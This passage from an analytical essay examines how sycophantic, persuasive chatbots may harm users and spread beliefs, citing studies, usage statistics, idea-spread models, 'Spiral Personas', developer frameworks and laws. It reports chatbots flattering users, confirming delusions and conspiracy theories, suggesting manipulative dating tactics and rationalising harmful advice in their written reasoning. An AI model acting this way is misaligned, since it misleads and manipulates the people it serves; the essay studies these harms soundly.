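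Every group in the experiments received advice, so part of the difference may come from the other chatbot making people more willing to apologise, and the results don't show how sycophantic advice compares with thinking the conflict over alone. The researchers also asked for fairly ambiguous conflicts in the live chat, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Participants stated their intentions immediately, so nobody knows how many later apologised.

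### What people do with a chatbot's help

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's chatbot, using an automated tool designed to protect users' privacy. Some of the researchers, including the two first authors, work at Anthropic.

They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone less in charge of their own life:

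- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could give the user false beliefs. For example, it could convince someone that a forest full of endangered species is worthless scrubland.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands a moral judgement to the AI. For example, the AI might pronounce the user's partner "toxic" without asking what matters to the user.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over a decision or action that should express their values, such as what to write to someone they love.

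The second of these comes close to value corruption, because Sharma and colleagues judge a person's choices by whether they fit that person's own deeper values. Following advice or losing a skill doesn't count by itself; for example, someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is no less in charge of their life.

For each kind, the tool rated the severity of the potential harm rather than the actual harm, because a transcript usually doesn't show what the user did next. Reality distortion was the kind most often rated severe, in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which made the other problems more likely. Potential harm was concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle, health and wellness.

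Even a low rate can affect many people. If one conversation in 2,000 carried a severe risk, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 such conversations. The researchers also found users who had acted on conspiracy theories that the AI had confirmed. Others regretted sending messages the AI had written for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

In one pattern, users asked the AI what to say to a romantic interest, sent its words almost unchanged and came back for the next message, sometimes more than 100 times in a single conversation. The AI supplied emojis, told them how many hours to wait before replying and suggested manipulative tactics. In another pattern, users called the AI "master" or "guru" and asked its permission for basic decisions.

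Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This agrees with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, and it comes from people using a chatbot for their own purposes. But people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, and those who later regretted the advice may never have gone back to change their rating.

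Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released new models around that time, but the researchers don't claim the models caused the rise. People may have come to trust AI with more personal matters, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The researchers also tested a preference model, a type of reward model used in training, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential for distortion, so rewarding harmlessness as well as helpfulness doesn't reliably remove the incentive.

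### Delusions and dependence

In some much stranger conversations that Sharma and colleagues found, the AI told users that their elaborate stories of persecution were "CONFIRMED", or accepted that they had a grandiose spiritual identity. Sharma and colleagues also cite work by Østergaard and colleagues that links long conversations with AI to delusions and to harm outside the conversation. Case reports like these can show that something happens but not how often, because nobody counts the people who had similar conversations and stayed well.

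OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's active users showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that about 0.01% of messages contained such signs (The Star, *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations*, 2025). It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that a similar share showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (Zeff, *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, 2025). With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

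Those numbers depend heavily on how well OpenAI can detect rare conditions in text. If its method wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, about 70% of the apparent cases of psychosis or mania would be false alarms.

Even perfect detection wouldn't show whether ChatGPT had caused or worsened these people's problems. A chatbot might trigger a delusion or make an existing one worse. Or people who are already ill might talk to chatbots more than others do, perhaps because chatbots are available at any hour and will keep discussing the same subject. The same is true of attachment, since lonely people may seek out chatbots, and chatbots may also replace time with other people. Each of these would raise OpenAI's figures, and among 800 million people, many will be psychotic or manic in a given week for reasons unrelated to AI.

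The evidence that chatbots can worsen delusions is stronger than the evidence that they can start them. Mehta and colleagues found that users were more likely to endorse a delusion after the chatbot had done so. But everyone in their study had already experienced delusions, so it can't show how often chatbots make healthy people ill.

OpenAI's tests suggest that its chatbot often handled such conversations badly before an update in October 2025. After the update, the rate at which the model followed the company's rules rose from 27% to 92% on test prompts related to psychosis and from 50% to 97% on those about emotional dependence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built these tests around cases its models were still getting wrong, so the failure rate in ordinary use was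 probably much lower.

A randomized experiment could show whether sycophantic chatbots cause mania or attract people already vulnerable to it. If a company randomly assigned users to a more or less sycophantic version of its chatbot, both groups would contain equally vulnerable people. If signs of mania then became more common in one group, the version must be responsible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.10%, the company would need about 150,000 users in each group, a small share of ChatGPT's users. It would be wrong to give people a version that the company suspects of causing psychosis, but companies could re-examine A/B tests they have already run. Those tests might be too short to detect delusions that take weeks to develop.

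### Whether approval is what the user wants

A human-AI safety problem, strictly defined, requires an AI that is trying to do what its user wants. If training has taught the AI to pursue something else, the harm comes from a training failure. Many cases since 2024 could fit either description, depending on whether a user's approval counts as what the user wants.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to leave her sister's wedding early and, to please her, it says she did nothing wrong. The damage to her relationship with her sister is a human-AI safety problem if she wanted whatever answer she would rate highest that night, because the chatbot did what she wanted. If she instead wanted to know whether she owed her sister an apology, the chatbot was pursuing the wrong goal.

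| Case | If approval is what the user wants | If approval is only evidence of what the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| The AI falsely confirms a booking | Human-AI safety problem | Training failure |
| The AI flatters its users, like the updated GPT-4o | Human-AI safety problem | Training failure |
| The AI tells the woman she was right because she will like it | Human-AI safety problem | Training failure |
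| The AI misjudges her quarrel because it heard only her side | Human-AI safety problem | Human-AI safety problem |
| The AI writes the message a user asked for, and he later regrets sending it | Human-AI safety problem | Human-AI safety problem |

The booking is a good reason to reject the first reading. The traveller gives a thumbs-up because he thinks he has a seat on the plane. Nobody would say he wanted the false confirmation, so his approval can't be the same thing as what he wants. Flattery is a less clear example. Many people would value a chatbot's praise less if they knew it would have praised anything, but some may know this and still want the encouragement.

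On the second reading, most of the harm in the experiment by Williams and colleagues came from a training failure, as did the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI treated that episode as a training failure because the model did things the company hadn't intended. The romantic messages are the clearest human-AI safety problem, because users asked for them and the AI needed no hidden interest in a good rating to supply them. When a chatbot confirms a delusion, the cause could be a training failure, if it has learned to agree with people, or a human-AI safety problem, if it has sincerely misjudged a strange story.

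You often can't tell from a transcript whether the AI was trying to please the woman or misjudged the quarrel, since it could say "You did nothing wrong" in either case. A developer could test this by giving the AI the sister's account as well and asking the question from her side. If the AI now says that the sister did nothing wrong, it is probably siding with whoever is asking.

The AI's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to whether it means well. Williams and colleagues had their trained chatbots write out their reasoning before replying, and the chatbots almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This is weak evidence that they were well-meaning but mistaken, because they justified whatever the training had rewarded, even if this meant misreading the facts about the user.

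The distinction matters because better training signals could in principle remove the training failures. They would do less for someone who asks an AI to run his love life, since protecting him would require the AI to refuse or question a sincere request. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings for such conversations might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. If someone would still want to defer after careful thought, it is hard to say the AI has harmed his values.

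Asking users for their ratings later would give a better signal, but it would still miss some harm. The man who stopped paying his brother's rent would probably have given his adviser a thumbs-up that evening. A year later, after his brother had lost the flat, he might have taken it back. But if the adviser's argument had permanently changed what he thought he owed his brother, he would still approve, and training on his rating would reward the adviser for that argument.

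## How harmful ideas could spread through a population

If an AI's argument permanently changes what a man thinks he owes his brother, he may repeat the argument to his friends and bring up his children to share his new belief. How far the idea spreads depends on how many people each believer convinces and how long they keep believing it. AI could increase both, even if no single conversation has a dramatic effect.

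### Just above and just below the threshold

Suppose each believer tells 20 people about an idea and 4% of them adopt it. Each believer then converts 0.8 people on average, those people convert another 0.64, and so on. Counting the first believer, an average of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 people come to believe the idea before it stops spreading.

If 6% adopt the idea, each believer convinces an average of 1.2 others, and the idea can keep growing. In the fiftieth round, a chain gains about 9,000 new believers on average. But about two-thirds of these chains die out early because the first few believers happen to convince nobody.

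In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, expected persuasion technology to improve gradually and defences to improve too, so that people's collective ability to work out what is true would get worse, but not massively. He thought even minor improvements in persuasion could matter a great deal. One of his examples is software that coaches a speaker and makes their requests 30% more likely to succeed. That would raise a 4% success rate to 5.2%, and the number of new believers each believer recruits from 0.8 to 1.04, which is just enough for the idea to keep growing. Another example is a tool that makes an idea spread 10% better. That would raise 0.8 only to 0.88, and the average chain would grow from 5 people to about 8. The same tool can therefore matter far more for an idea close to the threshold of one new recruit per believer than for one far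 below it.

The calculation leaves out several things that happen to real ideas:

- **Saturation.** An idea runs out of new people to convince. If everyone mixes evenly and each believer spreads the idea only once, 1.2 falls to 1 when a sixth of the population has adopted it, and the spread ends at about 31%. Real friends also share friends, which slows it sooner.
- **Correction.** If somebody talks one new believer in five out of the idea before he passes it on, 1.2 becomes 0.96 and the chain eventually dies out.
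- **Rival ideas.** A competing idea can win over the same people. It can also make existing believers more determined.
- **Discovery.** People can arrive at an idea by looking at the world, without hearing it from a believer. This helps accurate ideas more than false ones.

### Selection for ideas that spread

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), AI safety researcher Beth Barnes explained why the ideas AI helps spread may not be the true ones. She drew heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, another researcher on advanced AI. Ideologies already compete, and they succeed partly by getting followers to recruit others and keeping them from leaving. This selection is currently weak because truth also helps an idea spread, chance plays a large part, and people copy ideas badly, as when a child keeps only half of her parents' religion.

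Persuasive AI could make children more likely to keep their parents' beliefs, including harmful ones. If 60% of children keep a belief their parents hold, and nobody returns to it after leaving, only 8% of family lines still hold it after five generations. If an AI tutor chosen by the parents raises that share to 90%, 59% of family lines still hold the belief after five generations.

Keeping believers can matter as much as recruiting them. Suppose each believer convinces one new person every five years and loses interest after four years on average. Each believer then recruits 0.8 others, so the group shrinks. If AI companions keep believers interested for six years on average, each recruits 1.2 others and the group grows, even though the idea is no more convincing to outsiders.

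Kokotajlo predicted fewer and stronger ideologies because he expected some to have better tools than others. A large movement has more money and more data about its members, so it can build better tools, and the tools improve with use. Central control of the tools would also prevent the movement from splitting. If every ideology had equally good tools, he thought the balance between them might not change. The number of ideologies could also stay the same while each became harder to leave, and public debate would suffer in that case too.

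AI tools can change the balance between two ideas even when both sides have the same tools, depending on how the tools work. In the table below, holders of an accurate idea mention it to a few people, and holders of an aggressive one tell everybody they can. The AI raises both groups' success rates by 4 percentage points.

| | Accurate idea | Aggressive idea |
|---|---|---|
| People each believer tells | 5 | 20 |
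| Share who adopt it without AI | 12% | 2% |
| New believers per believer without AI | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share who adopt it with AI | 16% | 6% |
| New believers per believer with AI | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The first idea led because it was accurate. The AI makes accuracy matter less, so the idea with more people promoting it wins. If the AI instead multiplied everyone's success by 1.5, the accurate idea would stay ahead, at 0.9 to 0.6. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o moved people about as many points towards conspiracy theories as away from them, which suggests that the table may be closer to reality, at least where the AI is free to lie.

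Barnes expected fear to make things worse. Once people know that a stranger's AI might convert them or their children, they have a good reason to allow only material that agrees with what they already think. Groups might then cut themselves off from one another almost completely, and an authoritarian state could become very stable. Both could happen even if nobody wants a worse society. For example, a parent may buy a tutor that teaches only the family's views to protect the child from manipulation.

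*Risks from AI persuasion* also gives reasons to doubt all this. People who were easy to manipulate would have done badly during human evolution, so there shouldn't be many easy ways to manipulate people. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Many strange beliefs may also be ways of showing loyalty to a group, in which case they are easier to change but affect people's actions less. Experiments have since found that a chatbot can shift political opinions by around ten points in one conversation, but most of that shift fades within months. This fits Barnes's view that people are influenced most by those they spend a lot of time with, such as friends and partners. She thought AI might matter mainly by taking on that role.

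### When people and AI learn from each other

People also influence AI, because developers train models on what people write and on which answers they like. A model can therefore learn an opinion from people and repeat it to users as advice, and the next model can learn it from what those users write and approve of.

Barnes thought this could do harm even if nobody set out to build a persuasive system. In the future she considered most typical, users give an assistant its best ratings on contentious subjects when it argues well for what they already believe and presents a weak version of the other side, so it learns to do this more. Cheng and colleagues found that participants preferred the chatbot that took their side in a quarrel, which makes this scenario more plausible than it was in 2021.

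Two simple versions of the loop have opposite effects. Suppose that in each round everyone moves a tenth of the way towards what the AI tells them. If the AI tells everyone the average of their opinions, that average stays the same, but the differences between people shrink by a tenth each round. After ten rounds, 35% of the original spread is left, even though nobody has made a new argument or found new evidence.

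Now suppose the AI flatters each person by telling him a version of his own opinion that is 20% further from the average. Everyone's distance from the average then grows by 2% a round and doubles after 35 rounds. This produces something like the separate groups Barnes feared. When the AI instead gives everyone the same answer, people who might have objected to a mistake may come to share it. A chatbot could have both effects if it repeats standard views on history but takes each user's side about his marriage.

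How far either process goes depends on how much people return to their earlier views between rounds. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 14% of the AI's effect on policy opinions remained after some ten months. If people likewise recovered 86% of their lost differences before each new round, the shared answer would reduce the spread of opinion only to about 98% of its original level. If they recovered only 10%, the spread would settle at about 53%. Someone who consults an AI every day has little time to return to their earlier views, and may hear the same view from friends who consult it too.

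Some evidence supports parts of the loop. Shapira and colleagues worked out how training on raters' mild preference for agreement can produce a model that agrees much more often. Mehta and colleagues found signs that chatbots and people with delusions influenced each other. But the first result is a calculation and the second comes from 19 people, so neither shows how strong the loop is in a whole population.

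### A culture that can do without people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humanity might lose control of its economy, culture and governments bit by bit, without any AI trying to seize power. Its argument about culture starts from the premise that cultures could be cruel or absurd, but always had to keep their people alive and productive enough to compete with their neighbours. A sect that forbade farming, for example, would have starved or lost its members.

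If AI does the farming, that sect can survive, and so can many other ways of life that are bad for the people in them. AI would also produce much of what people read, watch and talk to. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the result as a transformation of cultural evolution in which the new material may exploit human weaknesses. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the three areas to affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers have reasons to promote a culture that approves of it, and people who might have resisted through politics will have less economic power to do so.

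The best reply accepts the point about past cultures but denies that it leads to disaster. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would still choose what to consume even if AI produced everything, because by default they would own the capital and receive the income from it. Some would fall for products that exploit them, as some do now, but they would visibly do badly and lose status. People who chose things that helped them flourish would do well, and others would copy them. An ideology in favour of human extinction could survive even if its followers stopped working, but it would still have to attract customers who very much want to live.

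The reply is persuasive about visible harms. If a man watches videos for 14 hours a day and loses his job and friends, his neighbours can learn from it. But the man who stopped paying his brother's rent has more money than before, so people who copy whoever seems to be flourishing may copy him. The reply also relies on wealth staying in human hands, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that wealth will become very concentrated. A few owners would then largely decide which culture is profitable, and they might not notice or care how that culture affected everyone else.

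The essay also describes how its own reply could fail. In its scenario, about 20 leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs, and their AIs don't seek power but do waste some resources on goals that nobody values. People who hand more decisions to these AIs get ahead of their neighbours and adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as that the distant future doesn't matter. They prefer assistants that play down what humanity is losing. People who object start fewer AI companies and own a shrinking share of the economy, and those who join in tend to change their minds so that they can feel sensible. The beliefs spread because they suit the people who are getting ahead, and hardly anyone needs to be persuaded. Because the AIs are somewhat misaligned, the scenario only partly illustrates harm from AI that does what people want.

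Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the harm. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters drew attention to their demands about AI by striking in 2023. He also expects countries to follow different paths, because their laws, welfare systems and politics differ.

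Comparison between countries may be a more important protection here than resistance. If one country's AI tutors teach children something foolish, people can compare them with children elsewhere, and lock-in is less likely while such comparisons remain possible. Resistance is less dependable against bad ideas. The textile workers could see the machines that threatened their wages, but someone who has adopted a harmful belief usually regards it as his own and sees nothing to resist. Resistance can also spread harmful ideas. In Jedlička's account, the printing press helped people challenge the Church's authority and plausibly contributed to the religious wars that followed.

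### Chatbot personas that users pass on

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes what may be a small real case of ideas spreading between people and AI. Adele Lopez read hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, on Reddit and a few other websites. Users said they had "awakened" a conscious being in their chatbot. The chatbots' personas shared an odd set of interests, especially spirals, recursion and their own awareness, so she called them Spiral Personas.

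Many of the accounts followed a similar course:

1. A user, most often of GPT-4o, reported that a persona had emerged. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often begun by pasting in a "seed", which is a prompt someone else had written to bring out such a persona.
2. The user introduced the persona online, and the two began to post together. The persona's text gradually replaced the user's own.
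3. The pair started a project. Some wrote and shared new seeds. Others made "spores", which are files that describe a persona in enough detail to recreate it later or in another company's model. Some published manifestos that they hoped would end up in the training data of future models.

Lopez found almost no cases like this from before January 2025, a few after that, and a sudden increase at the start of April. The increase came before the sycophantic update OpenAI released in late April, so she thinks an update on 27 March is the more likely cause. Heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism seemed to make people more susceptible. Most users weren't psychotic, and the effects varied widely. She believes the personas prevented some suicides and caused others.

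She compares the harmful relationships to parasitism, noting that a parasite need not intend harm. A follow-up, *Persona Parasitology*, uses what biologists know about parasites to ask what the comparison predicts. One reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested instead that users who believe the personas are conscious and in danger may pass them on out of misguided kindness. In that case, the belief that chatbots suffer would drive the spread, and the personas would depend on it.

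Lopez went looking for such accounts, so her sample can't show how common they are, and it leaves out people who kept their personas private. She also can't observe which habits came before the persona and which came after. CivAI, a group that has published its own account, says that personas started projects in about 30% of cases, but that is a share of the cases found, which may be unusually striking.

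The sudden increase also has two possible explanations. Many users' personas may have come from a common source, or the personas may have spread from one user to another. Lopez thinks GPT-4o was almost the only model to produce these personas without being asked, which suggests a common source. The seeds suggest that personas also spread between users. She tried a few seeds on a later model, GPT-5, and they worked about half the time. But if 1,000 people see a seed and only one of them tries it, each post creates half a new persona on average, and the chain soon ends unless something else starts new ones. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know how many users had seen a seed or another user's persona before their own appeared.

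### Correction can spread as well

The forces that could spread false beliefs could also spread corrections. An AI can weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and in experiments by Costello and colleagues, hearing the case against a theory had a much larger effect on what participants said they would post than hearing the case for it. This is the most encouraging evidence in the debate because posting spreads ideas to other people, although the posts were hypothetical.

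In the example where each believer creates 1.2 new ones, correction has to stop more than one believer in six from passing the idea on for the idea to decline. If talking to an accurate AI stops half of the believers who do it, more than a third of all believers must have such a conversation, and they may not want to. But many people already ask a general-purpose assistant about their health, the news or their homework, and it can correct them even if they weren't looking for an argument. An extremist group first has to persuade people to use its chatbot, so accurate assistants have a large advantage for as long as most people use them.

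Kokotajlo and Barnes drew different lessons from recent history. Kokotajlo hoped that truth might win if every side of a debate had powerful software for making arguments, but thought it improbable because two decades of widespread internet use didn't seem to have had that effect. Barnes thought that most past alarms about a decline in public reasoning had been mistaken, and that social media probably hadn't increased polarisation. Neither offers a measurement that could settle the question. Even if we knew the effects of social media, we could infer little from them about assistants that answer questions one person at a time.

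Correction probably has the advantage on questions with a checkable answer, provided that developers keep their assistants accurate and users don't switch to ones that agree with them. Values are harder to correct, because an assistant that tries may itself spread a mistake to millions of people. It is also unclear who should decide which assistants count as accurate. Barnes warned that whoever controls the most persuasive systems may eventually be able to change any such standard to suit themselves, so it matters whether people adopt trustworthy assistants before then.

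Most experiments so far have measured how the AI affects the person who talks to it. To find out whether harm or correction spreads to other people, researchers could assign whole groups, such as schools or villages, to assistants that behave differently, and then question members who never used one. If a false belief becomes rarer among those members too, the correction is spreading. If they only come to think more alike, or become more hostile to other groups, the assistant has changed how the group thinks without making it better informed.

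## Rules and training against manipulation, 2021 to 2026

Barnes wanted people to adopt trustworthy assistants before persuasive AI became powerful. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, she suggested that developers train models to be truthful rather than to hold particular values, avoid training on naive customer feedback, and prohibit customers from using models to persuade or manipulate. The best-known case of a developer going against her advice on feedback is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which was trained using thumbs-up ratings as a reward.

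She also considered what the rest of society could do. People could limit how much time they spend with highly persuasive AI, but she thought this would be hard because everyone was so excited about building it. They could learn to tell systems that inform from systems that manipulate, and ban or label the manipulative ones. They could use AI to filter what they read, as Christiano proposed the same year. She was most hopeful about filters and telling the systems apart, and doubted that teaching critical thinking would be enough.

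Her main worry was that persuasion is much cheaper to train than correct explanation. She calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour to have 30 million ten-minute chats and report their opinions afterward. A developer who wants to train a model to explain things correctly needs experts to check each explanation. One reader replied that the gap is widest in philosophy, because anyone can report whether a philosophical argument persuaded them, but nobody knows what makes such an argument correct. The adviser in the rent case would be hard to train for the same reason.

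In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, technology companies under pressure to stop fake news unintentionally build a system for persuading people. They post automated corrections and keep improving whichever ones change the most minds, while experts and authorities decide what people should end up believing.

### Thresholds for dangerous persuasion

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a possible source of catastrophe. The OpenAI framework of 2023 for preparing for dangerous capabilities tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion in April 2025. A capability now has to create a risk that meets five criteria before OpenAI tracks it:

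- There is a plausible way for it to cause severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure it.
- The harm would be severe, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria and that many of its risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", but it didn't go through the criteria one by one. Measurement seems the least likely obstacle, since Hackenburg and colleagues have measured how far many models shift opinions. Severity is more debatable, because a chatbot with 800 million users that gravely harmed the mental health of one in 100,000 would injure 8,000 people. The last criterion is the hardest to meet, because people don't immediately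 feel a slow change in their values and might not learn that it is irreversible until it is too late to prevent.

The framework also describes safeguards against two main sources of harm, malicious users and misaligned models. The man who stopped paying his brother's rent wasn't malicious, and his adviser was trying to help him. Even if OpenAI put persuasion back on the list, it could still have no safeguard designed for a case like his.

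Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected to the change. He pointed out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion wasn't even among the research categories, which OpenAI keeps for risks it doesn't yet understand well enough to track. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or deal with it through its existing rules on how models behave and how customers use them.

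According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying and investigates misuse, including covert influence operations. It also supports technical standards and state laws for recording where content came from. These measures help against people who use AI to hide their own role. However, they do less to protect someone who knows they are talking to a chatbot, since Krügel and colleagues found that people followed moral advice whether or not it was labeled as coming from AI.

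OpenAI restored manipulation to its published risk categories in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

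This makes sense for influence operations. A propagandist running hundreds of accounts leaves a pattern that investigators can find, and a test of the model wouldn't reveal who will misuse it. But monitoring for coordinated campaigns would detect little when millions of sincere users each get slightly bad advice. The document's definition of manipulation, "strategic distortion of human behavior", also fits a campaign better than a mistake. Its examples of severe harm include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, which doesn't describe a gradual change in a population's values.

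Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 as a critical capability level, a point at which a model may need stronger safeguards. The level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing additional harm on a severe scale.

The company based the threshold on its research into how AI manipulates people. A test that Akbulut and colleagues later developed there could detect a model that is unusually good at changing people's minds, regardless of anyone's intent. However, the threshold is about misuse, so it would apply to the rent adviser only if someone who wanted to do severe harm could use the same ability.

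OpenAI's list may change again. In August 2026, it said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives reasons unrelated to persuasion, citing an attack by its agents on the company Hugging Face and signs that a new model had reached a critical level of hacking ability.

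### What developers ask of their models

Developers now address unintended influence mostly in the documents that describe how a model should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. In February 2025, OpenAI described its aim as helping users make their own best decisions without steering them towards an agenda. In October 2026, it reorganised the document around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

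The new version includes principles for strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users and developers may explicitly ask a model to take a point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it guesses that the user wants to hear it. In one example, a model helping someone compare job offers may use the person's earlier remark that predictable hours matter to them, as long as it shows that it is doing so and lets them correct it.

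These rules address unintended harm because they apply to ordinary help as well as abuse. They would only partly protect the man in the rent case. He asked for the strongest argument, so the rules would allow his adviser to argue one side. If it had also shown its assumptions, he might have noticed the step that doesn't follow. But the adviser had missed that step too, and a model can't point out an assumption it hasn't detected.

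Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar in philosophy and practice to the old one. He complained that several principles already settle many of the new examples, so readers learn little from them about the difficult cases. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contained a warning that the company's models didn't yet fully follow it. CNA reported that OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* came with the same warning a year later.

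Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning, and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Anthropic accepts users relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. It also wants Claude to be careful about promoting its own views, because Claude talks to so many people that it could affect a whole society's opinions.

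This document comes closest of all the rules here to addressing the problem Dai described, because it refers to what a person would accept on reflection and to the combined effect of many conversations. Its disclosure test would expose an adviser that picks arguments for their power to convince, but not one that sincerely believes a bad argument and would willingly explain every step. Training may also work against the document, since the Anthropic preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested sometimes scored the more distorting reply higher.

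### What the law covers

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems. The ban applies only if a case meets all of these conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive".
2. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
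3. Someone therefore makes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, either to that person or to others.

The ban can cover harm that nobody intended. An effect on behaviour is enough, and under the Act's preamble the provider need not have meant to cause significant harm. It is unclear whether a model that learned to manipulate from training on user ratings does so "purposefully", as the ban requires. Nobody chose the technique on purpose, but a court might decide that the training had selected the technique to manipulate users.

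In the rent case, the harm to the brother counts even though he never used the adviser, and losing a home is probably significant harm. The case would still probably fail, because the adviser made an honest error in an argument its user had asked for. It would also be hard to prove that the man stopped paying because of the adviser. A company that randomly assigns users to two versions of an adviser would have much better evidence, because it could compare how many users of each version cut off their relatives.

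The Act protects decisions, so it is poorly suited to addressing value corruption. A person's values can change over years without any single decision that a court could identify as harmful.

China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, cover chatbots that imitate a personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 prohibited emotional manipulation and the use of "emotional traps" to push users into unreasonable decisions. It barred providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives or create dependence. It also required them to watch for signs of dependence and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

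A ban on designing for dependence applies to what a company intends, so it would miss a companion that becomes addictive by accident. The duty to watch for dependence would cover that companion, because the provider must act whatever the cause. Barnes had expected governments to discuss banning tactics such as emotional guilt-tripping but never to enforce a ban, so the Chinese draft went further than her central forecast on this point. But the draft wouldn't do much about an adviser that people consult for five minutes a day without emotional attachment.

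### What training and warnings have achieved

Developers can reduce sycophancy by measuring it and training against it. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. In OpenAI's own test, the rate fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to 5.2% for the standard version of GPT-5. In early measurements of real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

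The drawback was that many users complained that GPT-5 was cold. Within days, OpenAI gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again, and it then made GPT-5 warmer. The two models also differed in many other ways, so the change in training may not explain the whole improvement. OpenAI also decided what counted as sycophantic, and a sycophancy score can't detect bad advice that doesn't flatter anyone.

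Telling a model to be accurate takes less work. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, this instruction made GPT-4o about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and only slightly less effective at refuting them. But it protects people only while the operator leaves it in place, and it doesn't settle moral questions, such as what a man owes his brother.

Changing how a chatbot chooses its evidence can also help. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, five times as many participants found the rule with random examples as with an ordinary chatbot, and nobody had to judge the participants' values. An adviser could do something similar by collecting considerations about a decision before it learns which way the user leans. The conversation would be less personal, however, and random examples work only if there is a suitable list to draw from.

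The evidence on warnings is mixed. They protected most of the simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' model, but those users were ideal reasoners, and real people are not. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, labeling advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference. Specific corrections, like those Costello and colleagues gave at the end of each session, seem to work better. But they require someone to know which claims were false, which may be why general warnings are much more common.

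### A patient who won't take her tablets

Suppose a woman with high blood pressure refuses to take tablets because she feels well and hates to think of herself as ill. The tablets would cut her ten-year risk of a stroke from 10% to 7%. Her AI adviser can give her those figures and ask what bothers her about the tablets. Or it can tell her a true story about a woman her age who had a stroke and no longer recognised her granddaughter. It would pick that story because it knows she has a granddaughter and predicts that the story will frighten her most.

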